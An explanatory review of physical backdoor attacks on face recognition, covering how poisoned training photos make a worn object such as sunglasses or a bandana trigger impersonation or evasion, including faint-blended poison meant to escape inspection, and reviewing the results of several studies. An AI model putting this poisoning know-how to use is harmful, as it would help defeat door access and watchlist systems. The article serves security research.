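# Worn objects as backdoor triggers in face recognition

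## How face recognition works and how a worn object can become a backdoor

A backdoor in a face recognition model is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves normally on ordinary photographs, but when a certain feature, called the trigger, appears in the picture, the model gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance. The trigger can be something a person wears, such as sunglasses, a strip of white tape, or a bandana. The model will then identify different people wearing the same object as the same target identity.

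Much of the research on backdoors uses digital triggers, such as a block of random pixels, rather than worn objects. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* that an attacker can insert digital triggers only with access to the image-processing software while the system is in use. A worn object needs no such access, because the camera records it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) ran the first test with real glasses, on five people, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. In their scenario, a company has replaced its office badges with face recognition, and the attacker wants the system to identify them as an employee who may enter most rooms.

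### Two kinds of system

A classifier works from a fixed list of people. The final layer of the network has one output for each person on the list, and a function called softmax turns those outputs into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier then returns the most probable name. Wenger and colleagues built classifiers for ten volunteers, and Chen and colleagues built theirs for 1,283 people who appear in YouTube videos. Some classifiers require a minimum confidence. Chen and colleagues accepted a name only if its probability was above 0.85 and counted everything else as "not sure".

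Researchers with few photographs rarely train such a network from scratch. Wenger and colleagues started with networks that already worked well on faces, gave them a new final layer and trained only the last two layers on their own pictures. With either method, the network can only name people on its list. It gives a stranger one of those names or, if there is a minimum confidence, perhaps none. Adding a person to the list requires retraining.

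The alternative is a system that compares faces and has no built-in list. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a study of complete face recognition systems, describe the usual order of work. One network finds the face in the picture. Software then rotates and scales the face to a standard position, and another network checks that it belongs to a live person and not to a printed photo. A last network turns the face into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in the systems they tested). Training pulls embeddings of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart. To compare photographs *a* and *b*, most current systems use the cosine similarity of the embeddings *f(a)* and *f(b)*:

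$$S(a,b)=\frac{f(a)\cdot f(b)}{\lVert f(a)\rVert\,\lVert f(b)\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent faces, is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. *AuraMask* (2026), which designs photo filters against face recognition, treats two embeddings as the same person if they are within a tuned distance of each other. A face recognition system stores a reference embedding for each user at enrolment, so adding a user doesn't require retraining the network. Later it compares a new photograph either with one stored embedding, to check whether this is the phone's owner, for example, or with all of them, to find out who the person is.

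Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, observe that earlier work mostly attacked closed-list classifiers, while practical systems commonly compare embeddings. Le Roux and colleagues call the closed-list setting unrealistic. In a classifier, the target identity is one of the outputs, so an attacker can use it to label poisoned photographs. In an embedding system, the people it recognizes need not appear in the training data, and it's much less obvious how to label poisoned photographs. A high success rate against a classifier is therefore good evidence about classifiers but only suggestive about most systems in use.

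### Planting the backdoor

Chen and colleagues take the term "backdoor" from ordinary software, where it means malicious code that lets in anyone who knows, for instance, a secret password. An attacker can create a backdoor in a neural network without writing such code, by adding examples to the training data from which the network learns the backdoor during ordinary training.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to make a penalty called the loss small. For a classifier the usual loss *ℓ* on one photograph is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the name on the label. A confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. For a training set of *n* clean photographs and *m* poisoned ones, Wenger and colleagues split the total into two parts:

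$$\min_{\theta}\;\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)}_{\text{clean images}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,x'_j,y_t)}_{\text{poisoned images}}$$

Here *xᵢ* is a clean photograph and *yᵢ* is the name of the person in it. Each *x′ⱼ* is a photograph of somebody wearing the trigger object, labelled with the target's name, *yₜ*, instead of the wearer's. The left-hand sum is small when the network identifies ordinary faces correctly, and the right-hand sum is small when it outputs *yₜ* for people wearing the object. Only the attacker knows that there are two sums. Whoever trains the model minimises the total over a single folder of *n + m* labelled pictures, so the attacker doesn't need to control the training code or know the network's design.

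Training can reduce the loss on correctly labeled and mislabeled photographs together. In an invented example, an office of 20 people trains a classifier for its doors on 50 photographs of each person, 1,000 in all. Someone with access to the folder adds ten photographs of each of six colleagues, all wearing the same pair of green-framed glasses, and labels all 60 as Dana, who may enter every room. One of the six is Marek. Early in training, the network gives a photograph of Marek in the glasses a probability of 0.02 of being Dana, for a loss of 3.9. Assigning Marek's face to Dana would raise the loss on his 50 ordinary photographs, which are labeled with his own name. The glasses distinguish the two sets of photographs, and they also appear on five other people labeled as Dana, so training makes them strong evidence for Dana. The probability rises to 0.97 and the loss falls to 0.03.

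Months later Ines, who was not among the six, puts on the glasses and walks up to the door. The camera takes a picture, and the software finds and straightens the face. If the attack works as the attacker hopes, the network returns Dana with a probability of 0.95 and the door opens, while without the glasses the network returns Ines. Experiments are needed to find out whether the association carries over to a seventh face, a turned head or evening light, and whether somebody else's green glasses would also open the door.

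A backdoor may go unnoticed during training. Wenger and colleagues compared training with and without a glasses backdoor, and the loss on clean photographs followed much the same course in both.

The pictures in Dana's folder are mislabelled poison ("dirty label" in Wenger and colleagues, "poison-label" in Le Roux and colleagues), and anyone who looked through the folder would find Marek in it. Correctly labelled poison, usually known as clean-label, avoids this problem. The attacker supplies pictures of Dana wearing the glasses, under Dana's own name. This trains the backdoor less effectively, because Dana's face already accounts for the label and the network gains little from using the glasses. *Wicked Oddities* (2025) deals with an attacker who can only contribute data for the target identity and knows nothing about the model or the other people in the training set. In its experiments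 on standard image collections, selecting which of the target's images to poison made such attacks more successful. Chen and colleagues and Wenger and colleagues both used mislabelled images, so their results are not direct evidence about the harder, correctly labelled kind of attack.

### Measuring it

Four numbers describe an experiment of this sort. In the invented office they come out as follows.

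- Attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target identity. If the office takes 100 new photographs of people other than Dana in the green glasses, and 92 come back as Dana, the rate is 92%.
- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model labels correctly. With 196 right out of 200 it is 98%.
- Poison rate is the number of poisoned images as a share of all training images: 60 of 1,060, or 5.7%. Some papers call it the injection rate.
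- Target-label share is the number of poisoned images as a share of the training images that carry the target identity's label: 60 of 110, or 55%.

An attack success rate means little without the clean accuracy. A broken model that answered "Dana" to every face would have an attack success rate of 100% but, in an office of 20, a clean accuracy of about 5%. Wenger and colleagues' results include a milder case. On DenseNet, one of their three network designs, clip-on earrings had a slightly higher attack success rate than white tape (85% versus 81%), but clean accuracy was only 63% with the earrings, compared with 94% with the tape. The clean model, the same network trained without poisoned images, got 100%. An office would soon stop using a door system that misidentified more than a third of ordinary faces, and some of the earrings' apparent successes may be ordinary misidentifications rather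 than effects of the trigger.

The clean model also provides a baseline. Wenger and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 10% for it, even though it has no backdoor. Those successes are presumably the target's own photographs, since the target is one person in ten.

Success rates from different papers don't always measure the same thing. Chen and colleagues count a success only if the model gives the target a probability above 0.85, while Wenger and colleagues' definition has no such condition. Chen and colleagues also test for false activation, in which the backdoor fires for an object or person the attacker did not intend. They put a different object on faces other than the target's and count how often the model identifies those faces as the target, with 0% as the ideal result. They drop the 0.85 requirement for this test, which makes it stricter because low-confidence misidentifications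 also count.

Poison rate, the share of all training images that are poisoned, differs widely between two studies, mostly because their datasets contain different numbers of people. Chen and colleagues report that about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 were enough, a rate of roughly 0.008%, while Wenger and colleagues put the requirement at 15 to 25%. The results are closer when measured by target-label share, the proportion of images under the target's name that are poisoned. An average person in the YouTube data has about 470 pictures, so 50 poisoned ones make up around a tenth of the images under the target's name. Wenger and colleagues had about 43 clean training pictures per volunteer, and a poison rate of 25% adds about 140 poisoned ones, which brings the target-label share to roughly three quarters. The two studies therefore differ by a factor of some 3,000 in poison rate but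 about eight in target-label share.

### Impersonation and evasion

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a test report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two aims an attacker can have. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to recognise them as a particular other person, for example to unlock that person's phone. In evasion, the attacker wants the system not to recognise them, whether it names someone else or no one. For example, a person on a watchlist might want to walk past a camera without setting off an alarm.

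Every impersonation is also an evasion, as Ngan and colleagues note, but the reverse isn't true. Evasion should be easier, since any wrong answer will do. If Ines puts on the green glasses and the system at the door identifies her as Marek, or returns "not sure", she has evaded recognition but still can't get into Dana's rooms. Attack success rate counts only impersonation. In the office test, the system may have correctly recognised all eight people it didn't identify as Dana, or none of them, and the attack success rate would be 92% either way.

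For systems that compare embeddings, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, describe the same aims in terms of distance. Impersonation brings the wearer's embedding close to the target's, and evasion, which they call dodging, moves it away from the wearer's enrolled embedding. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and evasion easier. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, may have seen this effect. They painted computed patterns on the faces of 20 people, several of whom reported that they could no longer unlock their own phones, perhaps because phone makers set a strict threshold. Le Roux and colleagues study impersonation but not evasion, and include a version in which an accomplice wears the trigger at enrolment.

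### The printed eyeglass frames of 2016

Glasses had fooled face recognition before anyone used them as a backdoor trigger. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) ruled out tampering with the training data and instead attacked finished classifiers whose inner workings they knew. They used a computer to keep adjusting the colours of a pair of eyeglass frames until photographs of one wearer scored high for a chosen other person. They printed the frames on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck them onto real ones. Three of the researchers wore them, indoors and at a fixed distance from the camera, and all three evaded recognition in at least 80% of images. Impersonation was less consistent. One passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of images and another for the actor Clive Owen in 16%, but these rates fell to 48% and zero when a match required a minimum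 confidence. Later attacks of this type have used more than glasses. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, report that flat accessories do less well against commercial systems and liveness checks, and that 3D-printed face coverings have got past four commercial anti-spoofing services. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested painted patterns, the best one lowered mean accuracy across ten models from 99.5% to 80.2%, but most of the stronger models stayed above 90%.

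In Sharif and colleagues' attack, the attacker has to compute the object's pattern against a particular model, and another wearer needs another pair. A backdoor attack tampers with the model instead, so the object can come from any shop. Chen and colleagues stress that different people can share one pair of ordinary glasses, and Wenger and colleagues chose all seven of their objects off the shelf. The attacker needs access to the training data rather than knowledge of the finished model.

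An arbitrary object should have little effect on a model that nobody has tampered with. Borsukiewicz and colleagues provide a rough check of this, finding that a random painted pattern, designed without computation, lowered accuracy only to 94.9%. But sunglasses hide the eyes, so they may cause errors even in a clean model. Anyone claiming that training planted the response therefore needs to run the same photographs through a clean model.

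## 2017: the first test with real glasses, on five people

In most of their tests, Chen and colleagues used software to paste a picture of glasses onto existing photographs, for both training and testing. Their best-known numbers come from these tests. At the end, they photographed five friends wearing real glasses, and those results were much more uneven.

### The data, the networks and the attacker

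The faces came from YouTube Aligned Face, a collection of frames from 3,425 videos of 1,595 people, with every face already aligned to a standard position. Chen and colleagues dropped anyone with fewer than 100 pictures, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They split the images into three separate sets for training, making poisoned images and testing, with ten test pictures per person.

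Chen and colleagues attacked two networks. DeepID has nine layers, and they trained all of them on pictures of 47 by 55 pixels. VGG-Face has 38 layers and takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. It had already been trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities, so they trained only the last layer. This setup represents a defender with many trustworthy photographs, because the poisoned images can change only that layer. When trained without poisoned images, DeepID had an accuracy of 97.83% on clean images and VGG-Face 99.56%. The minimum confidence of 0.85 applied to both networks.

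Because some people in the collection have far more pictures than others, Chen and colleagues drew 90 pictures of each person, 115,470 in all, for each pass through the training data. That probably explains the unusual numbers of poisoned images in their results, since 57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154 are 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of 115,470, rounded down. Even 57 images can matter in such a large collection, because the network trains on them repeatedly. If the target identity has an average number of pictures and the draw is even, DeepID would train on each of the 57 about 77 times in its 450 passes.

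The attacker in this study doesn't know the network's design or parameters and can't see the other training pictures. They can only add a small number of labelled images, and they must be able to label those images with the target's name. Chen and colleagues have in mind an insider on the team that collects the data. They contrast this with earlier work on poisoning, which often assumed that the attacker controlled about 20% of the training set. They make the poison from a separate pool of faces, so the attacker never edits a picture that the network also trains on. This is consistent with the attacker having no access to the other training pictures.

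The smallest number in the study, five poisoned images, comes from an attack whose trigger is one particular photograph rather than a worn object. The attacker takes a picture of, say, Kevin Satterfield, makes five copies with slight random noise in every pixel, and labels them Louisa Baileche. In all ten repetitions, the backdoored model identified the original picture and 20 new noisy copies as the target. The attack also worked with any of the 50 photographs of the five friends. But the test images were copies of a picture the network had more or less memorised, not new photographs of the same person.

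### Solid glasses and faint glasses

For the attacks with glasses, Chen and colleagues took two pictures from the internet, one of black-framed reading glasses and one of purple sunglasses, and scaled them to different sizes. Let *x* be a photograph of a face, *g* the picture of the glasses and *G* the set of pixels that the glasses cover. The edited photograph *x′* is then

$$x'_{ij}=\begin{cases}\alpha\,g_{ij}+(1-\alpha)\,x_{ij} & \text{if } (i,j)\in G\\ x_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

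The blend ratio *α* sets how solid the glasses look. At *α* = 1 they hide what is underneath, as real frames do. At *α* = 0.2 each covered pixel moves only a fifth of the way towards the colour of the glasses. If a patch of skin has a brightness of 180 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the frame has a brightness of 30, solid glasses change the patch to 30 and faint ones change it to 150, a change most people would not notice around the eyes.

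The faint version is meant to get past anyone who looks through the training pictures. The attacker trains the model with faint glasses (*α* = 0.2) and later wears solid ones (*α* = 1). This can work even though the network has never seen the solid pattern, because training teaches it to treat whatever the poisoned photographs have in common as evidence for the target. Here, that is a slight darkening in the shape of the glasses. There is usually no upper limit on this evidence, so a darkening five times as strong tends to count for more.

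Chen and colleagues' clearest data on this come from another trigger, a picture of random static blended over the whole photograph. They trained DeepID with 115 poisoned images, using a blend ratio of 0.2. The model then classified 1.83% of test images as the target when the static was blended at 0.1, 53.74% at 0.2, and 97.43% at 0.5. With a Hello Kitty cartoon as the trigger, 115 poisoned images with a blend ratio of only 0.02 were enough for 83% success on test images blended at 0.2.

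A later theoretical study puts the same idea in a formula. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analyse a much simpler model, which adds up weighted features and chooses between two classes. For a trigger of strength *α*_test at test time, its attack success rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h_v-h_\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here *h_v* measures how strongly the trained model responds to the trigger, *h_μ* how strongly it responds to the features of the true class, and *σ* how much its scores vary from one image to the next. The cumulative normal distribution, *Φ*, turns the result into a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *h_v* is 5, *h_μ* is 2 and *σ* is 1. On the same model, a trigger of strength 0.2 gives Φ(−1), or 16%, and one of strength 1 gives Φ(3), or 99.9%. If the trigger had been so faint in training that *h_v*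 was only 1, even a full-strength trigger would give Φ(−1), and the attack would mostly fail.

In the simplest version of the theory, *h_v* rises with the strength of the trigger in training, then falls. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that a small weight on the trigger is enough. There is a hint of this in the 2017 data. With 1,154 poisoned images, static at 0.1 in testing succeeded 44.90% of the time if training had used 0.1, but 14.17% if training had used 0.2. This version of the theory describes a linear model with two classes, which DeepID is not, but Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in an ordinary image network.

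Other experiments suggest that the trick works in practice. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry credited Chen and colleagues with the idea and tested it on small pictures of animals and vehicles, with a pattern in the corners as the trigger. Wherever the faint pattern's success rate exceeded 20%, the full pattern raised it to essentially 100%. *A4O* (2025) weakened triggers step by step at test time and found that the success rate fell.

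It is less clear how well the faint glasses conceal the poison, because they hide the trigger but not the wrong label. Chen and colleagues tried a filter that deletes the 5% of training images that differ most from the average image. It caught none of the poison, but it ignores labels. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to find training images with implausible labels. With 100 poisoned images among 50,000, about 20 of the 100 were among the 300 most suspicious. Those images showed things like birds and trucks, and a person might find wrong labels harder to spot on the faces of 1,283 strangers.

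### Results on edited photographs

With solid, medium-sized glasses, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of around 90% on DeepID for both the reading glasses and the sunglasses. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98%, so the system's owner would have noticed nothing. When the glasses in the training images were faint, the results for the two types differed.

| Network | Glasses in the poisoned images | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
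|---|---|---|---|
| DeepID | Medium, either kind, solid | 57 | About 90% |
| DeepID | Medium purple sunglasses, faint | 57 | Above 90% |
| DeepID | Large black frames, faint | 57 | 7.25% |
| DeepID | Medium black frames, faint | 115 | 22.13% |
| DeepID | Either kind, any size, faint | 577 | Above 90% |
| VGG-Face | Medium purple sunglasses, solid | 115 | 86.30% |
| VGG-Face | Medium purple sunglasses, solid | 230 | 93.13% |
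| VGG-Face | Medium purple sunglasses, faint | 577 | 85.44% |
| VGG-Face | Medium purple sunglasses, faint | 1,154 | 95.12% |

A second size of the faint sunglasses also passed 90% with 57 images, but Chen and colleagues contradict themselves about which size, calling it large in one sentence and small in another.

The black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned images as the sunglasses to reach the same success rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is a matter of area. Sunglasses cover more of the face around the eyes than thin frames do, so they change more of the picture, and the network learns the association more easily. The formula for blending makes this a little more precise. The overall size of the change to a photograph is

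$$\lVert x'-x\rVert=\alpha\sqrt{\sum_{(i,j)\in G}(g_{ij}-x_{ij})^2}$$

If the contrast with the skin stays the same, an object with four times the area makes a change twice as large, while blending at 0.2 makes any object's change five times smaller. That would explain why the solid frames did as well as the solid sunglasses. At full strength, both changes may be more than large enough for the network to learn, while at a fifth of the strength only the change made by the sunglasses may be. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), which used other images and models, supports the general point that models learn backdoors faster when the trigger is larger or more visible.

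Area may not explain the whole gap, because the two pictures also differ in colour and shape. In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) changed only the colour. They edited black or white sunglasses onto photographs of celebrities and trained a shared model to misjudge hair colour. White sunglasses were better at making the model label black hair as blond (94.1% against 87.9%), and black ones at making it label blond hair as black (96.6% against 93.0%). These differences are much smaller than the gap between 7% and 90%. But their sunglasses were solid, and in 2017 the difference between the two objects was also hidden when the glasses were solid.

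How common an object is may also matter. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) concludes that an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the trigger, and what the clean data look like. In Flynn and colleagues' theory, a trigger works best if it changes the picture in a way that ordinary pictures rarely vary. Many people wear dark-framed glasses in videos, and the training set includes such people, labelled with their own names. Purple sunglasses are rarer. The figures reported in 2017 aren't enough to separate the effect of rarity from that of area. They also don't show whether large frames work better than medium ones, because the two figures for faint frames come from different numbers of poisoned images.

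VGG-Face was harder to attack with glasses, probably because its first 37 layers had learned from clean photographs to pick out features that identify a person, and glasses mostly don't identify anyone. The final layer can use only the output of those layers. This protection depended heavily on the trigger. The faint Hello Kitty needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 92.70%, while the random static needed only 11 to reach 99.86%.

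Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced the attack on edited photographs in *Fine-Pruning*, using DeepID and the same 1,283 people, to test defences. They pasted sunglasses onto pictures of 180 people and got a success rate of 100% with a clean accuracy of 97.8%. They used only 100 pictures per person, 90 of them for training, so the poisoned pictures outnumbered the target's own by two to one. Their result confirms that the backdoor works, but it doesn't show that 57 images are enough.

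### Five friends in front of a camera

For the physical test, Chen and colleagues used two ordinary pairs of glasses, one a pair of reading glasses with red frames and the other a pair of black sunglasses. Five friends wore each pair while someone photographed them from five angles, which produced 25 photographs per pair and 50 in total.

Each friend took a turn as the wearer. For each pair of glasses, Chen and colleagues used the wearer's five photographs as the test set and added the other four friends' 20 photographs to the training data under the target's name, so the network was never trained on the face it was tested on. They then added 0 to 180 edited pictures, made by blending a photograph of the real glasses onto YouTube faces, for a total of 20 to 200 poisoned images. They found that an attacker needs both real photographs and edited ones. This may not always hold, since Wenger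 and colleagues later activated a backdoor with a real object after poisoning a model with edited pictures alone.

Chen and colleagues plot the results for each person and give some of the values in the text. The table gives those values as numbers of photographs, because with five photographs per wearer the success rate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.

| Network | Glasses | Edited pictures | Wearer | Poisoned images | Test photographs recognised as the target |
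|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepID | Sunglasses | Faint | Persons 2 and 3 | 40 | 5 of 5 each |
| DeepID | Sunglasses | Faint | Persons 1, 4 and 5 | 200 | Fewer than 5 of 5 each |
| DeepID | Reading glasses | Faint | All five | 80 | At least 1 of 5 each |
| DeepID | Reading glasses | Faint | Person 5 | 200 | Fewer than 5 of 5 |
| DeepID | Reading glasses | Solid | Person 4 | 200 | 2 of 5 |
| VGG-Face | Reading glasses | None | Person 5 | 20 | 5 of 5 |
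| VGG-Face | Reading glasses | Solid | Person 4 | 40 | 4 of 5 |

Sunglasses again worked better than reading glasses, and edited pictures with solid glasses worked better than those with faint ones. Results varied widely by wearer. With sunglasses, the attack worked on every photograph of two friends after 40 poisoned images, but it still failed on at least one photograph of each of the other three after 200. It also worked on some photographs taken from extreme angles, where little more than the side of the glasses was visible.

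On VGG-Face the pattern from the edited photographs partly reversed. Person 5 succeeded in all five photographs with only the 20 real pictures in the training data and none of the edited ones the attack supposedly needs. On DeepID the same person did not succeed in all five even with 200 pictures. Chen and colleagues conclude that clean pretraining gives no extra protection against real glasses. Resolution may partly explain the difference between the models. If a face fills most of DeepID's 47-pixel-wide input, one pixel covers about three millimetres, roughly the thickness of a rim, so the image contains very little detail of the glasses. In VGG-Face's input the same rim is several pixels wide.

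With only five photographs per test, a backdoor that worked on 55% of photographs would still succeed on all five about one time in twenty. Across ten combinations of person and glasses, on two networks, one or two such lucky runs are quite possible. The 20% that every wearer reached in reading glasses is a single photograph. Chen and colleagues read it as proof that everyone has at least one angle that works, which they consider a severe threat. That is reasonable for a door that allows repeated attempts, but the backdoor would be much less useful to somebody who gets one attempt in front of a guard.

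The network also hadn't been trained to recognize the friends, so the glasses didn't have to override a correct identification. In the badge scenario, the attacker is an employee whose face the system has presumably learned under their own name. The edited test photographs were a harder test in this respect because they showed people the network had been trained to recognize.

Another gap is that all 50 photographs show someone in glasses. The 20 real pictures in the training data were camera photographs of people other than the target, all labeled with the target's name, among hundreds of thousands of frames from YouTube. The network might have learned to associate the target with the look of those photographs as well as with the glasses. Pictures of the same friends without glasses would have shown how much of the effect came from the glasses. Faint blending also can't hide the trigger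 in these 20 pictures, because the glasses are plainly visible on the wrong person.

The headline figure of over 90% success with around 50 poisoned images therefore applies to the edited photographs. The software put the same colours in the same pixel positions on every face, in both training and testing, which no camera will reproduce. With real glasses, the attack worked on between 20% and 100% of photographs, depending on the wearer, the glasses and the network. Wenger and colleagues describe these as "mixed results" on a small set of images, which seems fair. The physical test does show that a shop-bought pair of glasses can trigger a backdoor on a face the network has never seen.

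### The wrong glasses

People would soon notice a backdoor that any glasses could trigger, so Chen and colleagues tested whether other reading glasses and sunglasses activated it. The false activation rate was 0% in every setting, for solid and faint glasses and on both networks. They report 0% for the physical test too. If they photographed the wrong glasses in the same way as the right ones, the physical result is also some evidence that the look of the photographs did not trigger the backdoor.

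The zero is a little surprising, because any pair of sunglasses darkens the area around the eyes. For the edited photographs, the reason may be that the network was always trained on the same picture of glasses in the same position, so it could learn details that another picture lacks. Chen and colleagues show one example of wrong reading glasses and one of wrong sunglasses, but don't say how many they tried or how closely these resembled the originals. The result is good evidence that some other glasses don't trigger the backdoor, but later experiments with similar objects had different results.

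## 2020 to 2021: seven objects worn by ten volunteers

Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago ran a larger test three years after the one with five friends. They took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects, then trained classifiers to identify anyone wearing a particular object as one specific volunteer. Sunglasses and a bandana worked on nearly every photograph. Dots, tattoos and tape also worked well on most networks, but earrings didn't.

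The study exists in two versions, which draw different conclusions from largely the same photographs. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*, tested nine objects, three of them pairs of earrings, mostly on one network. They concluded that backdoors with real objects are much harder to carry out than earlier papers had suggested, because the object has to be on the face and because similar objects can set off the backdoor by accident. Yao (2020), a co-author, repeated this conclusion in a dissertation, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*. In the 2021 version, which covers seven objects and three networks, Wenger and colleagues call such attacks "a serious real-world threat" and stress that existing defences mostly missed them. The versions differ largely in emphasis, since in both of them most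 objects on the face worked as triggers and earrings did not.

### The volunteers and the photographs

The volunteers were six women and four men; six were Caucasian, three Asian and one Black. The university's ethics board approved the work, and every volunteer consented in writing. The researchers kept the photographs on a secure server and used them only for their own experiments. This protects the volunteers but prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests on the same pictures. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues described such collections as labour-intensive and a privacy concern, and expected the effort to discourage further research. Another group had to photograph ten volunteers of its own for *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) because no public collection existed.

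The seven objects were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, a strip of white tape, a bandana and a pair of clip-on earrings. In the 2020 version, Wenger and colleagues say they wanted objects of different sizes, some conspicuous and some not. The sunglasses were the largest and the earrings the smallest. Dots, tape or a tattoo on the face would attract attention in most offices, but sunglasses, a bandana or earrings would not.

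Of the 3,205 photographs, 535 are clean and 2,670 show somebody wearing an object. Each volunteer appears in at least 40 clean pictures and 144 with an object. All the pictures were taken with one phone, a Samsung Galaxy S9, indoors and outdoors, and they vary mainly in their backgrounds. The 2020 version describes the main test pictures as straight-on headshots in good light, which are an easier case than pictures from a camera above a door.

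It's hard to tell how many photographs each result is based on. If the pictures in the 2020 version's main set were divided evenly, there were 16 of each volunteer with each of the nine objects, or 160 per object. At the poison rate used, about 137 of those would have gone into training, leaving 23 for testing. One test photograph would then change the success rate by more than four percentage points, although averaging over several models reduces this effect. In the 2021 version, an even split of the 2,670 pictures would give about 380 per object and leave some 240 for testing. The split was probably less even, because more than a thousand of the pictures come from an extra set with varied lighting, clothes and accessories.

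### Training the models

Wenger and colleagues started with networks of three designs, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet, that had already been trained on large public collections of faces. According to *Supplementary Materials for “Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World”*, the networks identified between 81% and 83% of those faces correctly. The researchers then retrained the last layers of each network on images of the ten volunteers.

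For each backdoored model, they put 80% of the clean photographs into the training set and kept 20% for testing. They then picked photographs of one object at random, labelled them with the target's name and added them to the training set until it reached the desired poison rate. They used the remaining photographs of that object to measure attack success. They also enlarged the training set with mirrored, slightly rotated and slightly shifted copies.

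Every volunteer served in turn as the target identity, so each success rate in the main results is an average over ten models. This guards against choosing an unusually easy target. Testing seven objects on three networks with ten targets took 210 backdoored models at a single poison rate.

The design fixes two weaknesses of the 2017 test. The model has learned each wearer's face under their own name, and the training set includes pictures of the same people taken with the same phone but without the object.

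In the 2020 version, Wenger and colleagues constructed what they call the ideal training scenario for an attacker by searching for the settings that worked best with each object. They trained for 500 passes through the data with the earrings and 150 with the other objects. For the 2021 version, they chose one learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) for each network. They report that the backdoor also worked at a range of other learning rates, including those a careful owner would choose to get good results on clean photographs, so the success of the better objects doesn't seem to depend on lucky settings. In the 2020 version, however, even a modest change of learning rate could make the earrings much less effective.

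### Results by object and network

The table gives Wenger and colleagues' results, in percentages, at a poison rate of 25%. "Attack" is the attack success rate and "clean" is the clean accuracy.

| Object | VGG16 attack | VGG16 clean | ResNet50 attack | ResNet50 clean | DenseNet attack | DenseNet clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 |
| Bandana | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 94 |
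| Dots | 100 | 98 | 98 | 90 | 96 | 90 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 95 | 92 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 95 | 93 |
| White tape | 98 | 98 | 95 | 97 | 81 | 94 |
| Earrings | 69 | 92 | 58 | 89 | 85 | 63 |
| None (clean model) | 10 | 100 | 10 | 99 | 10 | 100 |

The researchers report success rates above 90% for every object except earrings, with a negligible effect on clean accuracy, which slightly overstates their results. Tape reached only 81% on DenseNet, with a standard deviation of eight points between targets, so some targets were noticeably harder to impersonate than others. The dots and both tattoos lowered ResNet50's clean accuracy by nine points. On a clean test set of about 107 photographs, that is roughly ten extra mistakes, which an owner who knew how accurate a clean model could be might well notice. Only the sunglasses left clean accuracy at 99% or more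 on all three networks.

The researchers also tested a digital trigger, a small square, on the same three network designs. It succeeded on 91% of images with VGG16, 98% with DenseNet and 100% with ResNet50. On VGG16, all six of the objects worn on the face succeeded more often than the square. A real object is harder to reproduce exactly because it moves, bends and catches the light, but in these photographs that reduced the attack's success little or not at all.

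Earrings had the lowest success rates on two of the networks and the lowest clean accuracy on all three. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to the earrings' position at the edge of the face. A success rate of 58% or 69% may be nearly useless to an attacker. Wenger and colleagues note in the 2020 version that the attacker can't test the finished model beforehand and may be arrested if the attack fails in front of the camera.

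### Why a clean model "succeeds" 10% of the time

The 10% in the last row of the table probably comes from photographs of the target, who is one of the ten volunteers. A clean model that recognised everyone despite the sunglasses or tape would score exactly 10%.

But the figure doesn't show that the clean models did recognise everybody. It is an average over ten targets, and a classifier gives each photograph exactly one of the ten names. If the same model and photographs serve for all ten targets, the shares must add up to 100%:

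$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\Pr(\text{model answers }t)=\frac{1}{10}$$

The average is therefore 10% however many mistakes the model makes. The standard deviation across targets is more informative. It would be 30 points if the objects made a clean model identify every wearer as the same volunteer, but the reported value is at most one point. So the objects did not bias the clean model toward any one volunteer, and the high success rates in the rest of the table must come from the poisoned training.

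Wenger and colleagues give one baseline for each network, not one for each object. They also don't report how often a clean model correctly recognised people wearing sunglasses. Without that figure, readers can't separate the backdoor's effect on evasion from the effect of covering the eyes.
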